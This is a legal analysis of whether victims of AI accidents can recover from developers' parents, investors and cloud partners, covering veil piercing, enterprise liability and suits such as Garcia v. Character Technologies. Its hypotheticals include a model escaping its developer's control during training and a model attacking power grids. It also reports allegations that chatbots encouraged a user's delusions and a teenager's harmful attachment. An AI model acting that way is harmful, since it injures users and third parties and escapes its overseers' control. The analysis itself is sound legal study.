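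Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, disputed the result. He studied 2,908 cases from 1658 to 2006 and counted fraud claims separately, because Thompson's method had divided them between contract and tort. Oh found that tort claimants succeeded slightly more often than contract creditors, and that fraud claims succeeded most often. In the years the earlier studies had covered, he found that tort claimants won 53% of the time and contract creditors 46%, according to *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*. The overall success rate he found, 48.5%, is also well above the rates in the other studies. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, cites a count by John Matheson that found a rate of only 32% for cases from 1990 to early 2008.

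Peterson (2017), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil by Tort Creditors*, sides with Oh. He finds that courts generally apply the same test to both groups but increasingly weigh the factors in favour of tort claimants. That may be true of judges' written opinions, but it is hard to see in the most recent sample in the table, where tort claimants won only 5 of 32 cases between 2006 and 2014. The sample is small, and the two sides classify claims differently, so the record does not establish whether victims of an AI accident would do better or worse than the developer's lenders.

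Oh and Thompson agree that courts pierce more often to reach individuals than to reach companies. Parent companies probably have better lawyers and better records than small-business owners, which may explain the difference. In *Disputing Limited Liability*, Boyd and Hoffman (2010) asked what a defendant could do to protect itself and concluded: "Very little, apart from being very big." This suggests that plaintiffs would have difficulty collecting from an investor as large as Alphabet.

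These percentages are more useful for comparing types of shareholder than for predicting a particular result. They don't measure a new claim's chance of success, because most disputes settle, many decisions go unreported, and lawyers drop hopeless cases.

The reasons judges give need similar care. In the cases after 1985, courts found that the company had too little capital in only 15%, but pierced in 88% of those. This need not contradict *Walkovszky*, because judges usually list several reasons together, and one who has decided to pierce will naturally mention the lack of capital. Such a judge will also naturally use the phrase "alter ego", which went with piercing 98% of the time and is almost another name for the result.

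Barnard and Oh (2026), in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, used AI to study a much larger set of opinions. They classified 1,000 by hand, trained a statistical model that also drew on classifications by Anthropic's Claude, and used the model to predict the outcomes of 16,202 more. They tested the theory that three policies explain all the cases: carrying out a statute's purpose, preventing misrepresentation by shareholders, and protecting the bankruptcy process. They found that thin capital and neglected formalities, which are not among the three, also matter. Combinations of words and phrases predicted the outcome better than any single traditional factor, which fits the idea that thin capital matters mainly when combined with another factor.

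*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined more than 300 cases in which claimants won. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived the creditor or siphoned money out of the company. Victims of an AI accident could rarely claim deception, since most of them would never have dealt with the developer. They would need evidence of siphoning, and siphoning is unlikely while the leading developers still rely on their investors' money.

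### Whether any court has reached public shareholders

The two American samples in the table contain 22 attempts in total to hold the shareholders of a public company liable, and all of them failed. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) found no successful claim against a company with dispersed shareholders among 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014.

The one partial exception is *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), in which the US Supreme Court made the shareholders of a bank holding company, apparently several thousand people, contribute to the debts of a failed bank that the company had owned. But a federal statute already required bank shareholders to pay an extra sum if their bank failed, and the Court was stopping them from using a holding company to avoid it. Thompson regards the case as one of a kind. It supports Hansmann and Kraakman's prediction that courts would look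 through funds designed to defeat a shareholder liability statute, but it does not suggest that a court would make index-fund investors pay for an AI accident without such a statute.

A public company can still be the target of veil piercing when it is the parent. If a court pierced the veil of an Alphabet subsidiary, Alphabet would pay and its share price would fall, but Alphabet's own shareholders would owe nothing more.

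### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

Courts often apply the law of the state of incorporation, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Musk formed xAI in Nevada in 2023.

Delaware courts require fraud or a similar injustice in the use of the corporate form. The injury that led to the lawsuit does not count as that injustice, because otherwise every unpaid victim could pierce the veil. Thompson found 11 cases under Delaware law, and the courts pierced the veil in none of them. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* counted 3 successes in 9 cases from 1996 to 2014. Both samples are tiny, and Delaware attracts large companies, whose veils courts seldom pierce anywhere.

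In 1986 the Texas Supreme Court allowed veil piercing for "constructive fraud", which needs no dishonest intent. The legislature responded three years later with a stricter test for contract creditors, who must now show that the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for the owner's direct personal benefit. Freeman Law's *Piercing the Corporate Veil in Texas* notes that the protection covers matters relating to a contract as well as the contract itself. The state's new business court enforces the rule strictly. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a dispute over a $29m investment that never arrived, in which the judge dismissed the piercing claim but let a separate fraud claim continue.

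If a SpaceX model shut down the power grid and a hospital patient died, her family could rely on the looser 1986 standard because she had no contract with SpaceX. The current statute would still stop them from relying on missed board meetings or other neglected formalities. A business that had paid to use the model would be in a weaker position. Texas appeals courts disagree about whether the statute protects an owner who personally lied to a customer. According to Ricks's *Fraud Is Now Legal in Texas (for Some People)*, three of these courts had accepted this protection by March 2021 and three had rejected it.

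Nevada's statute protects shareholders, directors and officers unless three conditions are met: the person influenced and governed the company, the two were inseparable in interest and ownership, and treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice. A judge, not a jury, decides the question. Victims must prove the first two conditions even if the judge reads "manifest injustice" generously.

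*The Political Commitment of the Supreme Court of Texas* (2025) traces Tesla's move out of Delaware to a Delaware court's rejection of Musk's pay package. Tort claims were not the reason Musk's companies left the state. For a stranger injured by an AI model, the choice among the three states probably matters less than their shared requirement of proving abuse as well as control.

### One business behind several companies

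Under enterprise liability, a court treats the companies in a group as a single business that is liable for the torts of each. Victims must prove that the companies really were one business, but they do not need to prove fraud.

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947) that the law recognises a company because a real business underlies it. So if the owners divide one business among several companies on paper, he thought a court should treat those companies as one business. Berle believed that judges were already doing this under other names, and Thompson quotes him calling their various exceptions "consistent and logical enough".

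Phillip Blumberg, who wrote a long treatise on corporate groups, was less satisfied with the courts. He thought the existing case law showed the "fundamental inadequacy" of rules that treat each company as separate. Limited liability developed to protect people who invested in companies, when one company generally could not own shares in another. States began to allow this around 1890, and a group could then put several layers of limited liability between a dangerous business and its investors. The usual arguments for limited liability, such as easy trading and safe diversification, justify only one of those layers. Blumberg wanted judges to ask whether a parent controls the companies in its group and whether they share money, managers, staff and a public name.

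*Walkovszky* shows how enterprise liability differs from piercing. The New York court explained that if the ten taxi companies were really one business, the injured man could pursue that larger business. He could then have collected from the assets of all ten companies, but not from Carlton's personal savings. Enterprise liability can reach sister companies that own no shares in the wrongdoer and, in Blumberg's version, the parent, but it does not reach individuals who own the group.

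American courts have accepted enterprise liability unevenly. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected it in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong* (2008), a case about a child's death in a fire started with a disposable lighter. The court held that shared names, offices, employees and accounts do not make one Texas company liable for another's debts without some abuse of the corporate form. China's 2023 Company Law, by contrast, expressly allows courts to pierce the veil between companies under the same parent, and *Reassessing Corporate Veil-Piercing in China* finds that judges have since pierced more readily and on less evidence. This could help the victims of a Chinese developer if they could sue in China.

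Lawyers also use "enterprise liability" for two unrelated ideas. One is industry-wide liability, which makes a whole industry liable for an injury when nobody can tell which manufacturer caused it. A federal court in New York accepted that theory in 1972 for children hurt by blasting caps, because the manufacturers had jointly controlled the risk through their trade association. The proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs to make frontier developers pay for each other's disasters is closer to industry-wide liability, since the developers are competitors with no common parent. The other idea is a general theory of tort law that a business should pay for the accidents it causes even if it was careful. That theory helps explain strict liability for defective products. It concerns when a developer is liable and gives victims no claim against the developer's shareholders.

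### *Bestfoods* and ordinary parents

The US Supreme Court set the main limit on parent liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a chemical company whose Michigan plant contaminated the soil and groundwater. A federal statute made anyone who had operated a polluting facility liable for cleaning it up, and the government argued that CPC's control of its subsidiary was enough to make it liable.

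The justices unanimously disagreed. The general rule is that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, and they found nothing in the pollution statute that changed this. The government could collect from CPC only by piercing the veil under the ordinary test or by showing that CPC had itself operated the plant, by managing or directing work connected with the leakage or disposal of waste.

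CPC's liability therefore depended largely on whom its people were working for. The Court presumed that someone who was an officer of both companies acted for the subsidiary when making decisions about the plant. It also accepted that a parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies. But one CPC employee, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a large part in dealing with the plant's pollution. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to examine his role.

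*Bestfoods* interprets one environmental statute, but it relies on general company law, and courts also cite it in cases that don't involve pollution. Economists have used the decision to test whether subsidiaries pollute more when their parents are better protected from liability.

A similar distinction would apply to an AI laboratory. A parent that approved the laboratory's budget and required it to have a safety policy would be acting as an ordinary parent. If an executive who worked only for the parent ordered the release of a model that had failed its safety tests, the parent would be liable for its own act. Like LoPucki's test, the rule gives parents a reason to stay uninvolved, since a parent that sent its own safety engineers into the laboratory would be creating evidence against itself.

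### The single economic unit in Europe

EU competition law takes nearly the opposite approach. It applies to "undertakings", which are economic units that may contain several companies. If a parent has decisive influence over a subsidiary that joins a price-fixing cartel, the parent owes the fine too. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a parent with all the shares is presumed to have such influence unless it proves otherwise. The fine can reach 10% of the whole group's annual worldwide turnover.

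Both investors and industrial parents have paid under this rule. Goldman Sachs owned the cable maker Prysmian through a private equity fund, and the Commission held it jointly liable for about €37m of Prysmian's cartel fine. Goldman had sold some of its shares but kept all the votes, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that the votes were enough to apply the presumption. In another 2021 case, *Sumal*, the Court allowed the victim of a cartel to sue a subsidiary for its parent's conduct, provided the subsidiary's business was connected with the cartel.

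Pargendler (2024) distinguishes the use of separate companies to divide assets among creditors from their use to divide regulatory duties. A legal system can disregard one kind of separation and keep the other. The EU does so in competition cases, because a fine based on a small subsidiary's turnover would be too small to deter a large group. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that could cause more harm than it could pay for, but the EU has not extended its rule to ordinary injury claims, which still start from limited liability under national company law.

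### The founders of Character Technologies and Alphabet

Two federal courts considered related arguments in AI cases in 2025. In the first, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who asked the Florida court to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that it had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that the usual rules did not give the court jurisdiction over the founders, but argued that they were the company's alter egos, so the court's jurisdiction over the company extended to them.

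On 21 May 2025 the court refused, for now, to dismiss the claims against the founders. Garcia had alleged that they directed the company, personally wrote much of the model's code, and founded the business to get around Google's safety rules. They then returned to Google in a $2.7bn deal that, she alleged, left only a shell behind. The court found that these allegations "conceivably could support an alter-ego theory". The founders had filed no evidence against the theory because the complaint never used the phrase "alter ego" and they had not realised Garcia was relying on it. The court gave her time to gather evidence about jurisdiction and let the founders renew their motion after 90 days.

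The ruling is a weak precedent because the court did not find that the founders were alter egos, and it considered the question only to decide whether they had to defend themselves in Florida. It separately allowed claims against Google for Google's own conduct. Most piercing claims accuse an owner of using a company to escape debts, but Garcia accused the founders of using one to escape safety rules. That allegation could be important in later cases, because if a court accepted escaping safety rules as an improper purpose, victims could pursue owners personally even if they had put plenty of money into the company.

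Alphabet did better in the second case, in which authors and artists sued Google in California for copying their work to train its AI models, and sued Alphabet as its parent. In September 2025 the court dismissed the claim against Alphabet with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. According to a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, they had to show that Alphabet had the legal right and the practical ability to stop the copying, along with a direct financial interest in it. They pointed to shared executives, Alphabet's strategic direction of AI and its general authority over Google. The court regarded these as normal features of a parent-subsidiary relationship, and found no allegation that Alphabet had helped to choose the data or train the models.

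The plaintiffs relied on a copyright doctrine rather than veil piercing, but the court's reasoning closely resembles that in *Bestfoods*. Alphabet's dismissal probably did them little harm, because Google stayed in the case and earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. A parent's separate legal status matters much more when its subsidiary cannot pay a judgment.

### Which AI investors the courts could reach

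Suppose Alphabet ran Google DeepMind as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary with its own staff, accounts and directors, and one of its models caused $1tn of harm. The victims could reasonably argue domination, because a laboratory that sells mainly to its own group depends on its parent for money, and Alphabet could close it at any time. But the victims would struggle to show misuse, because a research subsidiary is an ordinary arrangement and Alphabet would have funded it generously. An American court would probably refuse to pierce the veil.

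An English court would be even less likely to pierce the veil, and DeepMind began as an English company. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), English judges have done so only when someone uses a company to evade an existing obligation. When Alphabet sets up the laboratory, it has no such obligation to people whom a future model might injure.

Enterprise liability would change the result. The laboratory and the rest of Google share a name, computing power and products, and Google sells the models the laboratory trains. Under Blumberg's factors they are plainly one business, so the victims could reach the whole group's assets. Few American courts would allow that today. The victims' best argument would be that Google itself released the model, which would make Google a wrongdoer in its own right.

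Suppose instead that the $200bn developer in the earlier example sets up a subsidiary with only $100m to train its riskiest model. The parent lends it engineers, rents it chips, and has the right to buy the finished model for $1. The model escapes the subsidiary's control during training and causes $1tn of harm.

This is the strongest case for piercing. The subsidiary has no business except its parent's experiment, and the $1 price means the parent would receive the entire profit while leaving the risk with the subsidiary. Emails showing that the parent chose this structure because the experiment was too dangerous for the parent to run directly would be good evidence of an improper purpose. Enterprise liability would also fit, except in Texas.

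A well-advised parent could weaken the case considerably by appointing some independent directors, paying a fair price for the model and buying the subsidiary a few hundred million dollars of insurance. After *Radaszewski*, the insurance alone might persuade a court that the parent had behaved responsibly, even though it would cover less than a thousandth of the harm.

Piercing would also improve safety less than one might expect. If only the subsidiary's $100m were at stake, the $3bn precaution in the earlier example would save the group $0.6m on average. If the parent were certain that a court would pierce, the precaution would save it about $1.2bn, and if it thought the chance was one in four, about $0.3bn. The parent would reject the precaution in every case. Even if courts pierced reliably, the parent would owe no more than if it had trained the model itself, and $800bn of the harm would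 go unpaid. To collect the rest, the victims would have to pierce the parent's own veil, and the record suggests that they would fail if the parent were a public company.

It would be hard to argue that Amazon, a cloud provider with a minority stake in Anthropic, dominates the company, because it does not choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also has its own money, staff and customers, which makes it the opposite of what courts call an alter ego. In Thompson's sample, judges refused to pierce the veil in five of the six cases involving passive shareholders.

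Enterprise liability fails for a similar reason. Amazon and Anthropic do a great deal of business together, but they have no common parent and neither controls the other. Even under the EU's broader rule, they would probably not count as one economic unit, because Amazon has no votes in Anthropic that would support a presumption of decisive influence.

But if Amazon used its position as a supplier to overcharge Anthropic until Anthropic could not pay its victims, that would look like the siphoning that Gevurtz found in successful cases. Without control of Anthropic, it would still be a poor basis for piercing. The victims would do better to ask the bankruptcy court to recover the excessive payments. They would have to sue Amazon over its own conduct to hold it liable for the harm itself.

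## Suing a cloud partner or parent for its own conduct

Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own wrongful conduct. If the owner of a small delivery company runs someone over while driving one of its vans, the victim can sue her as the driver, just as if she owned no shares. In the same way, a parent or investor can be directly liable if its own wrongful conduct helped to cause the harm. The victim can bring this claim without piercing the veil or waiting for a legislature to change company law.

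Under direct liability, the amount a company owes depends on how the law divides damages among wrongdoers, not on how many shares it owns. In the earlier example of a $200bn developer that causes $1tn of harm, Amazon owed about $117bn under pro rata liability. Suppose a jury instead finds a cloud company 10% responsible for the same harm through its own negligence. Florida generally makes each negligent defendant pay only its own percentage, so the cloud company would owe $100bn even if it owned no shares.

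California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering. If $700bn of the harm were economic and the developer's $200bn all went towards that part, victims could collect the other $500bn from the cloud company. The cloud company would also owe $30bn for its 10% share of the non-economic harm. Victims could sue it without waiting for the developer to go bankrupt.

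### What a claimant must prove

A claimant can argue that the investor supplied a defective component. Under Florida law, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and the combination made the product defective and caused the harm.

Another theory is aiding and abetting. The developer must have committed a wrong, and the investor must have actually known about it and given substantial assistance. Carelessly missing the warning signs is not enough, and routine business services do not count as substantial assistance. Courts look at how much help the defendant gave and for how long, its relationship with the wrongdoer, and its state of mind.

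The third theory is ordinary negligence, where it is usually hardest to show that the investor had a duty of care. People generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Florida courts recognise a duty when the defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk that the defendant can control. American courts also impose a duty on people who take on safety work for someone else and do it carelessly, if their carelessness increases the danger or others rely on the work. This rule could cover a cloud company that volunteered to test a developer's models, but usually not one that made no such offer.

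A parent's financial decisions can occasionally make it liable. *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) arose from a fire that killed two workers at an Illinois oil refinery. Their families blamed spending cuts ordered by the refinery's parent company. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy through its own specific directions, disregards the subsidiary's interests, and could foresee the injury. Bad budgeting alone is not enough. The ruling goes a little further than *Bestfoods*, which treats supervising a subsidiary's budget as normal for a parent. It would matter most where a parent cut an AI laboratory's safety-testing budget but insisted on the original release date.

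### Google and Character.AI

The most detailed ruling on the liability of an AI developer's business partner comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. Garcia also tried to hold Character Technologies' founders liable as its alter egos. When it ruled, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that her allegations were true.

According to Garcia, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November to found Character Technologies, and released the Character.AI chatbot app about a year later. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the app's underlying model.

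In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services, including specialised chips, in exchange for a convertible note. Google held only that note when Garcia's son died in February 2024. That August, it agreed a $2.7bn deal for a non-exclusive licence to the company's model, rehired both founders and gave up the note. Under pro rata liability, the victims would first have had to argue that the note counted as shares, but Garcia's claims against Google did not depend on that question.

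Google argued that it was not a component supplier because none of its own technology was in Character.AI. The court agreed that Google would not be one if the startup had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. The court also cited her allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's chips as support for the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its technology into the app. The alleged defect was that the model seemed human, which led her son to read too much into what it wrote.

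The reasoning about the chips is the weakest part of the ruling. Garcia alleged that the chatbot was defective because it imitated a person, and the chips would have run a less humanlike model equally well. The allegation that Google built the original model is much more relevant to that defect.

On the aiding claim, the court thought it plausible that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, because Google's researchers had studied the dangers of Google's own models, including the risk that people would take a chatbot's words too seriously. The court also found that Google's help could have been substantial.

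Google relied partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed by ISIS in an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the terrorist group by letting it use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. The Florida court distinguished Google's cloud services because they were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. On this reasoning, a cloud company that rents standard servers to thousands of customers is fairly safe, while one that builds a computing cluster for a single AI developer is more exposed.

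The court also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. It did not explain how Google, which had not released the app, could control that risk, so this part of the ruling does little to help someone suing a cloud partner.

Garcia had also sued Alphabet, Google's parent, but her lawyers told the judge in April 2025 that she wanted to drop it from the case. She kept the right to sue it again. The court therefore never considered whether Alphabet itself had done anything wrong.

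Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury heard the evidence against Google, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling.

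*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Garcia, describes the ruling as a path to suing technology giants that supply "funds and digital infrastructure" for harmful products. The ruling supports this for infrastructure, but the court did not rely on Google's money, and the $2.7bn deal came too late to have contributed to the death.

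The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the component reasoning might make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Suppliers might then stop letting other businesses adapt their models, which would concentrate the industry further. He also noted that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problem after 2021, in which case Google would not have known of any continuing defect.

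Goldman is right that concerns about one model in 2021 are weak evidence of knowledge about a different company's app two years later. His larger worry is only partly justified, because Florida law still requires either a defective component or substantial participation in integrating it into the product. A developer that sells the same model to 10,000 businesses does not substantially participate in designing each of their products. It could still be liable if the model itself were defective, but that seems reasonable when the developer is the company best able to fix the defect.

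### The suits against Microsoft

Microsoft is instead accused of approving a dangerous model. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft that December. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the suit was the first to accuse an AI company over harm to someone other than the user.

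The estate alleges that Microsoft reviewed and approved GPT-4o before its release in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). If the estate can prove this, Microsoft did more than invest, because it had a chance to stop the release and knew of a specific reason to do so.

The estate would still have to show that Microsoft's approval made a difference. Microsoft could argue that OpenAI would have released GPT-4o anyway, or that a few more weeks of testing would not have revealed how the model responded to a paranoid user. The estate's best evidence would be a contract that let Microsoft block the release, together with test results showing that the model tended to agree with delusions.

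California has joined the Adams case to a dozen others, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's own estate has filed a separate suit against the same defendants, which is also going ahead. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits over suicides and other harm linked to ChatGPT in July 2026, and that lawyers expected at least 50. The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no known ruling on whether Microsoft's alleged approval could make it liable.

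One court has considered whether Microsoft aided a wrong by OpenAI, but the case did not involve an injury. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping. The January 2026 order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a very close relationship between the two companies. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1bn, build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models, and be OpenAI's only cloud supplier. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of the models for a year. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

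The judge's January order dismissed Musk's claims that Microsoft had interfered with a contract and unjustly enriched itself, but sent the aiding claim to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft was liable for aiding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported. The January order still helps later claimants because it shows that an aiding claim against an AI developer's main investor can reach trial after both sides have gathered evidence. A claim over a death would be harder to prove, though, because a general worry about AI safety is harder to connect to a particular death than an email about donors is to a broken promise.

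### Parent companies in the English courts

English judges have explained more fully than American ones when a parent owes a duty to people its subsidiary might injure. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and the operator's London-based parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted the water they used for drinking and farming. The UK Supreme Court held that ordinary negligence principles apply to a parent. A parent can acquire a duty by taking over, supervising or advising on the activity that causes the harm, but not merely by owning the subsidiary.

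Vedanta argued that it had only issued general policies for the whole group. The court said a parent can be liable if those policies are defective, if it trains the subsidiary's staff and enforces the policies, or if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then fails to do so. The court treated as important evidence a report Vedanta had published describing its oversight of environmental standards across the group. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

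In *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 Nigerians sued Shell's parent company and the subsidiary that ran its pipelines over oil spills in the Niger Delta. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent, partly because it thought the parent did not control the pipelines' operation. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that a parent may control a company but leave an activity to others, or may manage part of an activity without controlling the company. The important question is how far the parent took over or shared the management of the activity that did the damage. The main trial was later scheduled for 2027.

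This approach suits AI laboratories well, because a parent might ignore a laboratory's payroll but decide when the laboratory releases each model. It also weakens the incentive that *Bestfoods* gives parents to stay uninvolved. Under *Vedanta*, Alphabet could owe a duty even if it left safety testing entirely to Google DeepMind, provided it had told the public that it supervised the tests.

In both cases, the courts decided only whether the claim was strong enough to continue in England, not whether the parent was liable. On 14 November 2025, the High Court found two BHP parent companies liable for the collapse of the Fundão dam in Brazil ten years earlier. The claim is worth about £36bn, and Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable* (2025) describes it as the first in which a British parent has been found liable for the actions of an overseas subsidiary. Serle Court's *Município de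 Mariana v BHP [2025] EWHC 3001 (TCC)* reports that more than 620,000 people, businesses and municipalities brought the claim.

BHP did not have a majority of the company that ran the dam. Through subsidiaries, it owned 50% of Samarco, and the Brazilian mining company Vale owned the other half. The claimants put forward three grounds under Brazilian law:

- **Strict liability for pollution.** This succeeded. Brazilian law makes a "polluter" pay for environmental damage regardless of fault, and the judge held that BHP counted as one because it and Vale together controlled and directed Samarco.
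- **Negligence.** This also succeeded. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that BHP knew or should have known that the dam was unstable, because it had visible cracks and was leaking. BHP failed to follow the recommendations of several reports, and had Samarco keep raising the dam.
- **Abuse of power by a controlling shareholder.** This failed.

BHP was therefore held liable for its own conduct and for its control of Samarco, but the claim based on a shareholder's duties under company law failed. The negligence finding is a good example of direct liability. The pollution finding is closer to controller liability because it rested largely on BHP's ownership of Samarco and its power over the company.

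BHP was involved in Samarco in ways that are familiar from AI partnership agreements. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson, BHP took part in strategic and detailed operational decisions, accepted responsibility for assessing risks, audited Samarco and followed up the findings through a committee. A careful owner ought to do many of these things, but BHP's mistake was to let the dam grow after doing them.

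The ruling is limited as a precedent. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses that the judge applied Brazilian law to Brazilian facts, so she did not extend the duty in *Vedanta*. She decided only whether BHP was liable and left the amount of damages and the effect of earlier settlements to later stages. BHP said on the day of the judgment that it would appeal.

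### Which partnership rights would support a duty

Cloud companies' rights over AI developers became much clearer in January 2025, when staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

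The staff found that the cloud companies held significant rights to equity and to shares of revenue. Some also had certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and the partners could receive sensitive technical and business information. The public version describes many of these rights without naming the company that holds them. The staff were studying competition, so they did not examine who would be responsible for an accident.

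The terms have changed since then. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. A court would need the contract that was in force when the developer released the dangerous model.

| Right | What the partner gains | Support for a duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each release | A chance to stop a model before it harms anyone | Strong if the partner reviews safety |
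| Reviewing security or safety tests | Knowledge of specific dangers | Moderate, and stronger if the developer relies on the review |
| Exclusive hosting | The ability to switch the model off | Weak before the partner learns of a danger, stronger afterwards |
| A board seat or observer | Information, and perhaps one vote | Weak |

**Deployment approval** is the best basis for a duty because it comes closest to controlling the risk. The safety policies Microsoft published in 2023 describe a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which approved the release of models above a certain capability level. A partner that sits on such a board and approves a model has made its own safety decision. A right to approve releases for commercial reasons, such as protecting the partner's exclusive products, would be much weaker evidence.

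A cloud partner that reviews a developer's security takes on a duty only for the work it agrees to do. If it agrees to check whether hackers could steal a model, it has not promised to check whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. The partner would be more exposed to liability if the developer had cancelled its own tests because the partner was doing them. The review also produces evidence for an aiding claim, since a partner that receives a report about a specific danger can hardly deny knowing about it.

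**Exclusive hosting** matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a model begins attacking power grids on Monday, and its host learns of this on Tuesday. Only the host can shut the model down quickly, but it waits until Friday because the developer pays it $1bn a month. If the attacks did $100bn of harm before the host found out and $900bn afterwards, the victims would have a good claim against the host for most of the $900bn. They would have a poor claim for the first $100bn, unless the host had known earlier that the model was dangerous. This argument would not work for a model that people had already downloaded, because the host could not shut down their copies.

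An exclusive cloud deal is not in itself a wrong against the people a model injures. ChatGPT users who accused Microsoft of weakening OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud have lost their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. People injured by a model would have to connect the deal to their injuries, for example by showing that no other company could have switched the model off.

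**Board seats** add little to a claim against an investor. A director owes duties to the company, not to the investor that appointed her, and an investor that appoints one of seven directors cannot stop a release. Microsoft had only a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, and gave up the position in July 2024. The main risk to an investor with a board seat is that its director learns of a danger and tells the investor, which keeps helping the developer anyway.

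A partner could try to reduce its exposure by giving up its safety rights and keeping its commercial ones. That would be bad for safety, because cloud companies are among the few outsiders with the staff and access to examine an advanced model. Courts could discourage this by treating a careful review as good evidence that the partner met its duty, even if the review missed something. A partner can also have the developer promise to reimburse it for any damages, but that promise would be worth very little if an accident bankrupted the developer.

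### Component makers under the new EU directive

European victims will soon find it easier to sue the makers of AI components. The EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and its integration was within the manufacturer's control. A component can be intangible, so the rule covers a model that another company builds into its app. It also covers digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Victims can collect the whole sum from either company, which helps if the app's maker is a small startup.

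If this directive had governed Garcia's case, she would have had to show that Google supplied the model and that a defect in it made the app defective, but not that Google substantially participated in designing the app or knew of the danger. The EU has therefore accepted part of what Goldman feared. However, the directive does not hold component makers liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

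It is less certain whether renting out computing power makes a cloud company a component maker. The company could argue that its servers are more like electricity supplied to a factory than a part of the factory's product. Even if courts disagreed, victims would have to show that the computing service was defective, and chips that correctly run a dangerous model are working as intended.

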